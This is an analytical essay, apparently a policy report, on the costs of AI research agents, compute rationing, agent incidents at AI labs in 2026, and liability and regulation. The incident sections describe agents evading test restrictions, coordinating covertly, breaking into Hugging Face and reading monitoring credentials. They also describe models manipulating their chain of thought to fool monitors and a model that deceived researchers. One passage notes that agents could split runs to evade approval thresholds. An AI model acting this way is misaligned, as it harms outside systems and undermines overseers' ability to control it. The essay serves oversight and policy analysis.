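OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at the prices it charges outside developers. In late March 2026 the median researcher's daily use was worth $14, according to the investor Tunguz. By mid-August OpenAI put the median at more than $600 and the 90th percentile at more than $7,000. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a median of $2,400 for October, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000.

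For comparison, suppose a researcher costs the company $1 million a year in salary and shares, or $4,000 for each of 250 working days.

| Researcher | Agent use per day | Share of a $4,000 daily labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median, late March | $14 | 0.4% |
| Median, mid-August | $600 | 15% |
| Median, October | $2,400 | 60% |
| 90th percentile, mid-August | $7,000 | 175% |
| Heaviest users, reported in November | $23,000 | 575% |

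OpenAI pays less than this for the computing, because its list prices normally include a margin. But if the company is short of chips, every token its researchers use is one it cannot sell, so the list price is a fair measure of the revenue it gives up.

Researchers seem to value agents highly. The Rundown AI reports that in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That is close to Clymer and colleagues' threshold for automated research, which is half the staff. Respondents might give up fewer colleagues in practice, though, and people have misjudged how much AI helps them before.

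Spending on coding agents at OpenAI cannot keep growing at the recent rate. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures it at list prices. If OpenAI had 3,000 researchers who each matched the October median for usage every day, their agents would cost $2.6 billion a year. Four more doublings would raise that to $42 billion, most of the company's computing budget for 2026. So within months, either the price of running agents has to fall steeply or managers have to start limiting how many agents people use.

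### What ten thousand agents would cost

Based on OpenAI's October figures, an agent costs roughly $420 for eight hours ($2,400 divided by 5.7 agent-workdays), or $1,260 if it runs for 24 hours. The true price could be quite different, because this calculation divides a median by an average. The agents in Anthropic's weak-supervision experiment cost about $22 an hour, or $540 a day.

At $1,000 per agent per day, which is between those two prices, 10,000 agents would cost $3.65 billion a year. That is almost three-quarters of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, but only about a tenth of the $37 billion estimated for 2026. Monitoring the agents would add to the cost. OpenAI estimated in August that monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the activity they watch, with large differences between kinds of work, according to The Rundown AI.

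The agents also need chips for their experiments. The table assumes that a chip costs $2 an hour and that each agent keeps a fixed number of chips busy all year.

| Expense for 10,000 agents | Cost per year | Share of $37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | $3.65 billion | 10% |
| Monitoring them | $0.73 billion | 2% |
| Experiments on 10 chips each | $1.75 billion | 5% |
| Experiments on 100 chips each | $17.5 billion | 47% |
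| Experiments on 1,000 chips each | $175 billion | 473% |

OpenAI could afford 10,000 agents that mostly write code and run small experiments. But if each agent needed a thousand chips, the experiments alone would cost more than three times the company's total spending on computing.

The same arithmetic can be applied to Anthropic. If half of its roughly $40 billion a year went to R&D, 12% of that half would be $2.4 billion, enough for about 6,600 agents at $1,000 a day. If 80% of its 30,000 agents were waiting for people at any moment, about 6,000 would be working, which is close to the 6,600 estimate. The match may be luck because both numbers depend on so many assumptions, but it makes the 30,000 figure easier to believe.

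The 200,000 agents that *AI 2027* puts in March 2027 would cost $73 billion a year at this price, well above OpenAI's whole budget for 2026. They might be affordable a year later. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, which summarises an interview with Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, describes it as normal for new models to be three times cheaper to serve. If prices fell that much and OpenAI's budget tripled again, 200,000 agents would take about a sixth of it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to such growth. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects that OpenAI and Anthropic could rapidly increase their share of the world's AI chips for a few years, but that further growth would then require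 "an economic transformation".

### What researchers inside the companies find scarce

In early 2025, Forethought interviewed five researchers at leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* It asked them to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, which is 900 times the labour. Forethought's main conclusion from the interviews was that limited compute for experiments would probably hold progress back.

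Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has said that brilliant staff would not make up for having 100 times less compute. Similarly, Redwood Research's formula for algorithmic progress implies that with a hundredth of the experiment compute, progress would be about an eighth as fast, and staff would have to be 43 times as productive to compensate.

Epoch AI points out that a company that learns from the leaders what works can skip most of the exploration, which is where most of the money goes. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was following the leaders in this way when it came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Other Chinese developers also spend much less than the leaders. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute last year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Agents at a leading company would have nobody to copy, so they couldn't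 skip the exploration in this way.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the recent growth in models' capabilities has come from algorithmic progress, but that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true if companies find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, which use compute.

Some evidence suggests that agents have changed which inputs limit research. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an Anthropic researcher who told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". The post argues that METR may have credited AI with gains that came partly from extra chips. When researchers become twice as productive, each chip becomes more useful, so a sensible company buys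 more chips. Under Redwood's formula, doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. With compute unchanged, the same gain would take about 3.5 times the labour.

On that reading, compute would account for 36 of the 80 percentage points of Anthropic's speed-up that METR attributed to AI. The share is lower if chips become more expensive as the company buys more, which the post says is likely. According to Barlark, METR also expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. This is consistent with the researcher's view if Anthropic can keep buying chips as fast as its agents find uses for them.

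OpenAI's records do not show researchers running short of computing power. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. It rose alongside use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but the company's supply of chips also grew a great deal, and OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. A count of experiments is also hard to interpret. Another staff member quoted by Barlark describes people who can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, but all ten could be good small experiments, or nine could be wasted. OpenAI could make the count easier to interpret by publishing how many chip-hours the average experiment uses and how often its result changes what the company does.

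Agents can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, as Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal. Suppose 3,000 researchers had to share their experiment compute equally with 10,000 agents. Each would get 23% of what a researcher has now. If everyone used chips 2.3 times as efficiently, matching Opus 5.5's average in that test, each share would be worth 53% of a researcher's current one. Total output from the chips would more than double, but every researcher and agent would still have reason to ask for more.

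### Who may launch a large run

The chip shortage therefore limits large experiments more than it limits the number of agents. How much the shortage hurts a company depends on the elasticity of substitution, but at any plausible value the company would have to ration experiments to some extent, since 10,000 agents can propose far more than any company can pay for.

People make the top-level decisions about how to ration computing power. Rao says Anthropic will not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that makes customers harder to serve. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up a system. Such decisions are few enough for people to keep making them. With $37 billion to spend in a year, a company can afford at most 3,700 runs at $10 million each, or about 15 per working day, and at most 370 runs at $100 million each. Adding more agents does not raise these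 limits, so a company could keep requiring human approval for large runs with very little loss of speed.

Having a person approve each experiment below the threshold soon becomes impractical. If 10,000 agents each started one experiment a day costing $1,000, there would be 3.65 million experiments a year to approve. A company would more likely give agents a budget and let them decide how to spend it, as Google DeepMind already does with part of its computing power. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has discussed limiting the share of compute available to research agents. A cap on agents' total compute is harder to get around than a threshold per run, which an agent could evade by splitting one large run into many small ones.

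Expensive chips also give companies a reason to remove people from some decisions. At $2 per chip per hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $200,000 for every hour it sits idle because a run crashed while the person who could restart it was asleep. A company will want agents to handle the restart, and perhaps to choose what runs next when a job finishes early. When OpenAI restricted the use of one model, researchers soon found other work for the chips.

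Companies ration chips to avoid waste, so the people who approve large runs will mostly ask whether the result is worth the money. A misaligned agent's proposal could easily pass that test, since a flaw in the training data doesn't make the run more expensive. Approvers would have to check for such flaws separately, and a shortage of chips gives them no particular reason to do so.

Dean and Larsen's proposed logs would at least show how much agents decide. Each research job would have a named owner and, if an agent started it, a pointer to that agent. An auditor could add up the chip-hours that agents had allocated, separate large runs from small ones, and check whether a person had approved the large ones before they began.

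## Incidents and what companies did afterwards

Sceptics of a quick handover expect companies to pull back after failures, because badly controlled agents are expensive. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers, and Anthropic, Google and Meta reported similar incidents. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks and kept stricter safeguards afterwards. But its researchers used far more agents in late August than in July, and there is no public sign that any of the four companies permanently reduced the number or autonomy of its research agents.

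### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It used weaker safeguards than it does for customers, so that the tests would show the models' full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents, looking for answers to their test, got around the restrictions, compromised part of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

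Most of the damage came from agents running on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

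OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, repaired the affected service, removed exposed credentials and restarted the tests. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet. The leaders who handled the outage did not understand how much the agents had been communicating.

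OpenAI therefore stopped work on a large scale only after about eight weeks and a break-in at another company. That counts against the idea that companies pull back at the first sign of trouble. In fairness to the on-call staff, a company cannot halt its research at every alert. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and nearly all of those must be harmless or minor.

### What OpenAI stopped

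OpenAI found the agents through a security alert on 19 July and connected their activity to Hugging Face the next day. It then shut down the container service that supplies the isolated environments where models run code during training. The table shows what happened to each kind of work.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests | Early July | Restarted within days, before the break-in |
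| Container service for training | 20 July | Restored with many more restrictions |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the break-in | Resumed after two weeks |
| Largest planned run of reinforcement learning | After the break-in | Still on hold on 26 August |
| All research with the prototype | By 28 July | OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model |
| Work with Astra that fell short of new security rules | 7 August | Much of it still paused on 18 August |

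Astra was OpenAI's next flagship model. The limits of 7 August were a response to early evidence that it might have "critical" hacking abilities, the top level in OpenAI's safety policy, rather than to the break-in. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than a month later.

OpenAI reviewed the paused projects one by one to decide which could safely restart, and moved safety research to the new environments first. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes great cost and delays to the company's frontier research. OpenAI also reassigned staff to security, safety and alignment.

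If agents' time horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-week delay to all progress would leave a company's models with horizons about 8% shorter than they would otherwise have been. A five-week delay, about as long as the largest run had been on hold by late August, would make them 20% shorter. OpenAI probably lost less than that, since much of its other research continued. Such a pause would erase a two-week lead over competitors but not a lead of several months.

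### Where the chips went

In the week after 7 August, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The amount given to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. For these percentages to be consistent, other models must have been using about 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra-class models before the change (0.85 × 0.592 / 0.172). The table's figures are scaled so that the total in the first week is 100.

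| | Week before the limits | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The first row is some evidence for the view that companies will be careful. OpenAI cut the use of its best model, Astra, by more than half within a week, on preliminary evidence, and its researchers switched to other models. If the strongest model is the most dangerous one, this reduced the danger even though the chips stayed in use. OpenAI may also have lost more work than the change in total chip time shows. If an hour of chip time was worth twice as much when spent on Astra, the value of the work fell by 14%.

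People who expect competition to win can point to the total, which fell by only 2.3%. Researchers switched to other models rather than wait for the new environments to be ready, and much of what they learned may later have helped Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* calls the shift a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves in a company that wanted it to work. This is a little unfair, because the restriction was meant to keep one model in secure environments, and it did. But the shift is a good warning for anyone who hopes to slow AI development by restricting one model at a time.

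The July limits, by contrast, applied to a service that many training runs needed, and OpenAI reports that computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply after the shutdown. The total for early August was therefore already low, and the table does not show that research had returned to its old level. During the pause, most of the remaining computing power for Astra went to runs that tested the new safeguards.

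None of these figures covers the coding agents that do research for OpenAI's staff, and the use of those agents kept growing. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use rose from roughly $150 in July to about $600 by late August, while the company was restricting its training. The incident itself may have caused some of this growth, since researchers had to rebuild their workflows and could use agents to do it.

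The company's use of its research agents kept doubling roughly once a month until October, much as it had since the spring. This suggests that the company had not lost faith in them.

### Safeguards that stayed

OpenAI treated the incident as a set of faults it could fix. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for working around broken tools, and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that might have had no solution. Its monitors had covered most use of coding agents but not these tests. In later experiments, giving the model the instructions and software it runs with in ChatGPT made it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A company that has a fix like that has little reason to run fewer agents.

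The company now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The most severe alerts page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it, whereas staff are now expected to pause if they are unsure. The company has also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

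OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, so an incident that looks different would be a harder test.

These changes suggest that sceptics who predicted more human review after failures were at best half right. People now have more power to stop agents, but AI does more of the monitoring. Automated investigators decide which activity is worrying enough to page someone. OpenAI hopes that severe problems will eventually trigger a shutdown without any person involved, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon.

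The monitors also rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the company's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing". According to Kahn, newer models can manipulate what they write, and sometimes finish complex tasks without writing any reasoning. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. If OpenAI acts on that view, the July pause could be the first of several. But Pachocki also sees a strong argument for training much smarter models quickly, because defenders will need them.

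### A cancelled release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model was due to launch in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, it had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond the limits of its tasks.

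The cancellation is better evidence of restraint than the July pause, because the model had harmed nobody outside OpenAI and the company could have sold it. But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks before. The decision would have been harder for a company that had nothing else to sell, or whose rival already had a better model on the market.

The delay to the flagship line was short. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next version, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The report includes a test for deception and a section on using the model inside the company. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI had also released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Some early testers of the new models complained of unproductive loops and tasks that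 ended too soon, though OpenAI believes some of those testers had missed last-minute improvements.

Cancelling a release keeps a model away from customers, but the company can still use it. An agent that deceives researchers is at least as worrying when it writes training code as when it answers customers' emails. For takeover scenarios, the important question is whether the company let GPT-6.1 Astra do research after it failed its tests.

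### Break-ins at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

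Besides the configuration mistake, Anthropic blamed the models' behaviour, which it judged misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The diagnosis affects what a company does next, because an engineer can quickly correct a configuration mistake, but a reckless model may also be reckless in other work, including research.

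Still, Anthropic does not seem to have withdrawn its research agents on a large scale. In August, after the first disclosure, its researchers' agents were running far more hours than the researchers worked, and METR's team, which stayed until late October, found that progress had sped up. These findings rule out a deep and lasting cut, but Anthropic may have taken agents off a few sensitive jobs. The findings also cannot show whether the use of agents would have grown even faster without the incidents.

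Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, CNN reported in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*). Two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu described AI's help in building new models as a major factor in Google DeepMind's progress, so the lab was evidently still using it.

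All these agents were in cybersecurity tests, where their job was to break into systems. A company can therefore respond by isolating its tests better and leaving its research agents as they are. Whether that is enough depends on why the models misbehaved. OpenAI traced part of the problem to habits the models had learned in ordinary training, such as cheating when a task is too hard, and a research agent could have the same habits.

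### Three dismissed safety researchers

On 9 October, OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

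The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the reason given was the manner of communicating with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

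Both accounts could be partly true. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, and someone whose job is to inform evaluators could easily break a confidentiality rule while doing it. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened without knowing what the three researchers shared. A serious leak would justify dismissal at most companies, but firing them over a technical breach would suggest that OpenAI wanted the evaluators to know less.

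The effect on the remaining staff depends more on what they believe than on who was right. The researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. This would matter because information about problems does not always reach leaders. In May, an internal team at OpenAI saw the first signs of trouble, but the information did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. Clearer rules for reporting problems help only if employees still think that reporting is safe.

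However, two weeks before the dismissals, OpenAI gave up a flagship release after tests came out badly. People inside the company had persuaded it to do so, or at least had not been overruled, so internal caution seems to have influenced the decision. The dismissals suggest that such caution is less protected when it involves outsiders, though a single disputed case is weak evidence even for that.

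### How much a few cases can prove

OpenAI's records are the clearest evidence on whether a company cut back its research agents for good, and they show that the agents' work kept increasing after the incident. Between mid-August and November, the research organisation's use of agents per employee workday rose by 84%. Agents also completed more long tasks without help in October than in March. The incident did change the conditions under which agents work and what triggers a pause.

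These four incidents don't show that failures never lead to lasting cuts. If half of all such failures did, four companies in a row would still keep their agents one time in 16, even if their decisions were independent. In fact the decisions were closely linked, because all four incidents became public within about three months and involved similar tests, and each company could see that its rivals were carrying on.

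The public also hears only about some incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role quiet for long. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says that case prompted the admissions by Anthropic and Meta. According to Kahn, evidence emerged in early September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. Failures that damage only a company's own research are easier to keep private, and the company has the strongest reason to prevent them.

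Missed chances to pause are even harder to observe. The public would probably not know about the 27 June decision to let the test continue if nothing had happened afterwards. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a decision that makes it look worse, and doing so makes the rest of its account easier to believe. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident separately, but Axios reports that they had only six days to reconstruct what the agents did.

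No company has yet reported that its research agents ruined an expensive training run or planted a flaw in the next model. Such a failure would be the most direct test of the sceptics' claim. In the summer of 2026, companies could fix their tests and keep nearly all the benefits of delegation. After a failure by the research agents, they could keep those benefits only by continuing to trust the same agents with the same work.

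## Legal liability, regulation and insurance

After the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta largely decided for themselves what to change. Courts could make such failures more expensive, and regulators could forbid some uses of agents. None of the main AI safety laws in the United States or the EU limits how many research agents a company may run or how much they may do without supervision. These laws mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, though a few proposals are stricter.

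### When an agent harms an outsider

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. Its victim has to sue the company, usually for negligence. That means showing that the company owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

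B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent and L is the loss if the accident happens.

Suppose a safety reviewer costs $300,000 a year. A company would be negligent not to hire five more, for $1.5 million a year, if they would prevent a 1% yearly chance of more than $150 million in damage to others. Anthropic would need about 420 reviewers to read every flagged transcript. They would cost $126 million a year, so they would have to prevent far more harm before it was negligent not to hire them. Courts treat this comparison of cost and expected harm as a guide and rarely calculate anything. But it suggests that negligence law gives companies a strong reason to isolate their tests properly, which is cheap, and a much weaker reason to have people read most of what agents do.

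The next victim of an agent that escapes from a test will have an easier case than the first, because large developers can no longer say that such an escape was unforeseeable. However, many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a company whose servers an agent has entered may have lost only staff time and its customers' trust.

Victims of a break-in in the United States can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers intentional access to a computer without authorization. OpenAI and Anthropic had both meant to keep their tests isolated, so neither company seems to have intended the access. A plaintiff could argue that the agents' aims should count as the company's, as an employee's often do, but courts developed that rule for people. A company that knew its agents were getting out and let them continue would have a harder time arguing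 that it didn't intend the access.

Product liability is stricter, because a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if it was careful. It mainly concerns products that a company supplies to others. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, so it would not help a business like Hugging Face.

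An agent that a developer uses only for its own research will rarely be a product in this sense, but the model it helps to build usually will be. If agents put a flaw into that model and it injures a customer in Europe, the developer may owe damages even if none of its staff knew about the flaw. Under the directive, courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect where technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. These rules give developers a reason to check what their research agents produce, at least for models they plan to sell.

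### Harm that stays inside the company

If an agent ruins a training run, the company bears the loss and no outsider has a claim, except perhaps the company's shareholders. Shareholders of a Delaware corporation can sue its directors for ignoring warnings about a central risk, but they have to show bad faith and seldom win.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 exposed it to another kind of legal claim. Under American securities law, a company can owe investors damages if its registration statement (form S-1) left out an important risk, even unintentionally. A company protects itself by describing its risks in advance, so it has good reason to write thorough warnings about its agents but little additional reason to run fewer of them.

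Liability is least effective at preventing the hidden failures that matter in takeover scenarios. Suppose each flaw that an agent plants in a model causes $10 billion of harm to the public, but victims can trace only one in ten to its source. The developer would then expect to pay $1 billion per flaw, so it would spend too little on preventing them. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, and after an AI takeover there might be no court to order payment.

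### Insurance

Insurance could turn these risks into a yearly premium. Cyber insurers often expect customers to take precautions such as multi-factor authentication. An insurer of AI developers could similarly require tests with planted flaws, or charge more when many agents work unsupervised.

Some insurers have instead moved towards refusing the risk. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, whose policy forms many American insurers use, has allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. With an exclusion, the developer has to pay the full cost of an accident, but no insurer has a reason to inspect how the developer supervises its agents. The largest developers can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors, so they can run their agents without insurance if they have to. Even without the exclusion, a liability policy would not pay for a developer's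 own ruined training run, because it covers claims by other people.

### Rules already in force or about to be

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law prescribes no particular standards. A developer must explain whether and how it manages the risks, and could in principle explain that agents supervise other agents.

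SB 53 does cover internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The public will not see these assessments. Legislators amended the bill to make the summaries of internal risks confidential, limit some categories of reportable incident to cases that caused actual harm, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025).

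Two other state laws, in New York and Illinois, take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes duties similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first for a state law. An auditor could check whether a company supervises its agents as promised, but could not object if the company had promised little supervision.

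The EU's AI Act sets developers' duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of their models. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the safety reports signatories send to the EU's AI Office could also cover how much research they have delegated to AI. But the Act exempts research on models before they reach the market, so it may not cover a prototype that a company never sells, like the one behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

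| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Large developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
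| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that has only just reached $500 million. It would be negligible for the largest developers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. Removing a human check would save as much as the fine if it kept a cluster of 100,000 chips from standing idle for five hours. The European fine is much more serious, at $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion.

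California's fines apply to companies that break its rules on safety plans and reporting, so even a large fine would not make agents expensive to run. A company that published an honest safety plan and reported its incidents on time would owe no fine, however many research agents it ran.

Some agents may also go unreported. SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use of "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan writes in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. If this is still true when their later training is counted, as the law requires, Anthropic could leave agents running on those models out of its summaries.

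Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European legal texts and found that most could be read as covering internal use. The word "deploy" can often be read more broadly than "release to the public". They also looked at industries such as pesticides and dangerous pathogens, where rules can restrict what a company does on its own premises before it sells anything. The AI laws in the table regulate internal use mainly by requiring companies to provide information about it.

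Governments could reasonably start by gathering information. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy, since early rules could entrench mistakes and waiting too long could leave people unprotected. Companies know most about the technology, so they design the safeguards and the state checks their claims. To oversee delegation to AI agents, however, the state would need figures that these laws do not clearly require companies to provide, such as how much computing power agents may allocate without approval.

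### Emergency orders

The strongest federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. Much of the House version resembles SB 53, including quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but fines of up to $1 million would accumulate for each day a violation continued. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards at least every six months, and these assessments would cover internal use.

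Unlike the laws already passed, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which could stop a developer from using it as a research agent. An order could cover particular purposes or depend on particular safeguards. For example, the Secretary could let a model keep writing ordinary software but forbid its use in training its successor unless people reviewed the work.

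PolicyRisk reports that provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days and that final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that made no progress for 90 days would have models with horizons 43% shorter than without the pause. A company in a close race would fear that far more than a fine of $1 million a day, so the power to issue these orders could encourage better supervision even if no Secretary ever used it. It could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because their duty to report an incident begins only when they have good reason to believe it happened.

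A government order to switch off a model would usually come too late to stop an incident in progress. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI still took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A government department could hardly act faster, so its orders would be better suited to keeping a dangerous model switched off.

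The July text would also become outdated. It uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, and lets officials raise it but not lower it, even though better algorithms are reducing the compute needed to train capable models. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised version that adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk and sets a federal floor for AI legislation. The earlier text would have prevented states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

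### The kill switch and the monitoring bill

A second bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* links the bill to the Hugging Face break-in and warns that capable models may resist a shutdown, for instance by copying themselves elsewhere.

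The bill might not have applied to that break-in. Its draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test, although a lawyer could argue that the testing was no longer structured once they had left it. The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to others and that earns at least $500 million a year, which would probably exclude an unreleased prototype. The Secretary could widen these definitions by rule.

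Where the bill did apply, it could make a large workforce of agents harder to run. Companies would have 15 days to report any case in which a system hid its actions from a monitor or pursued a goal that nobody intended. If one in a thousand of the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag each week qualified, the company would have to file 100 reports a week. More agents would mean more reports, though the company might well have an agent do the paperwork.

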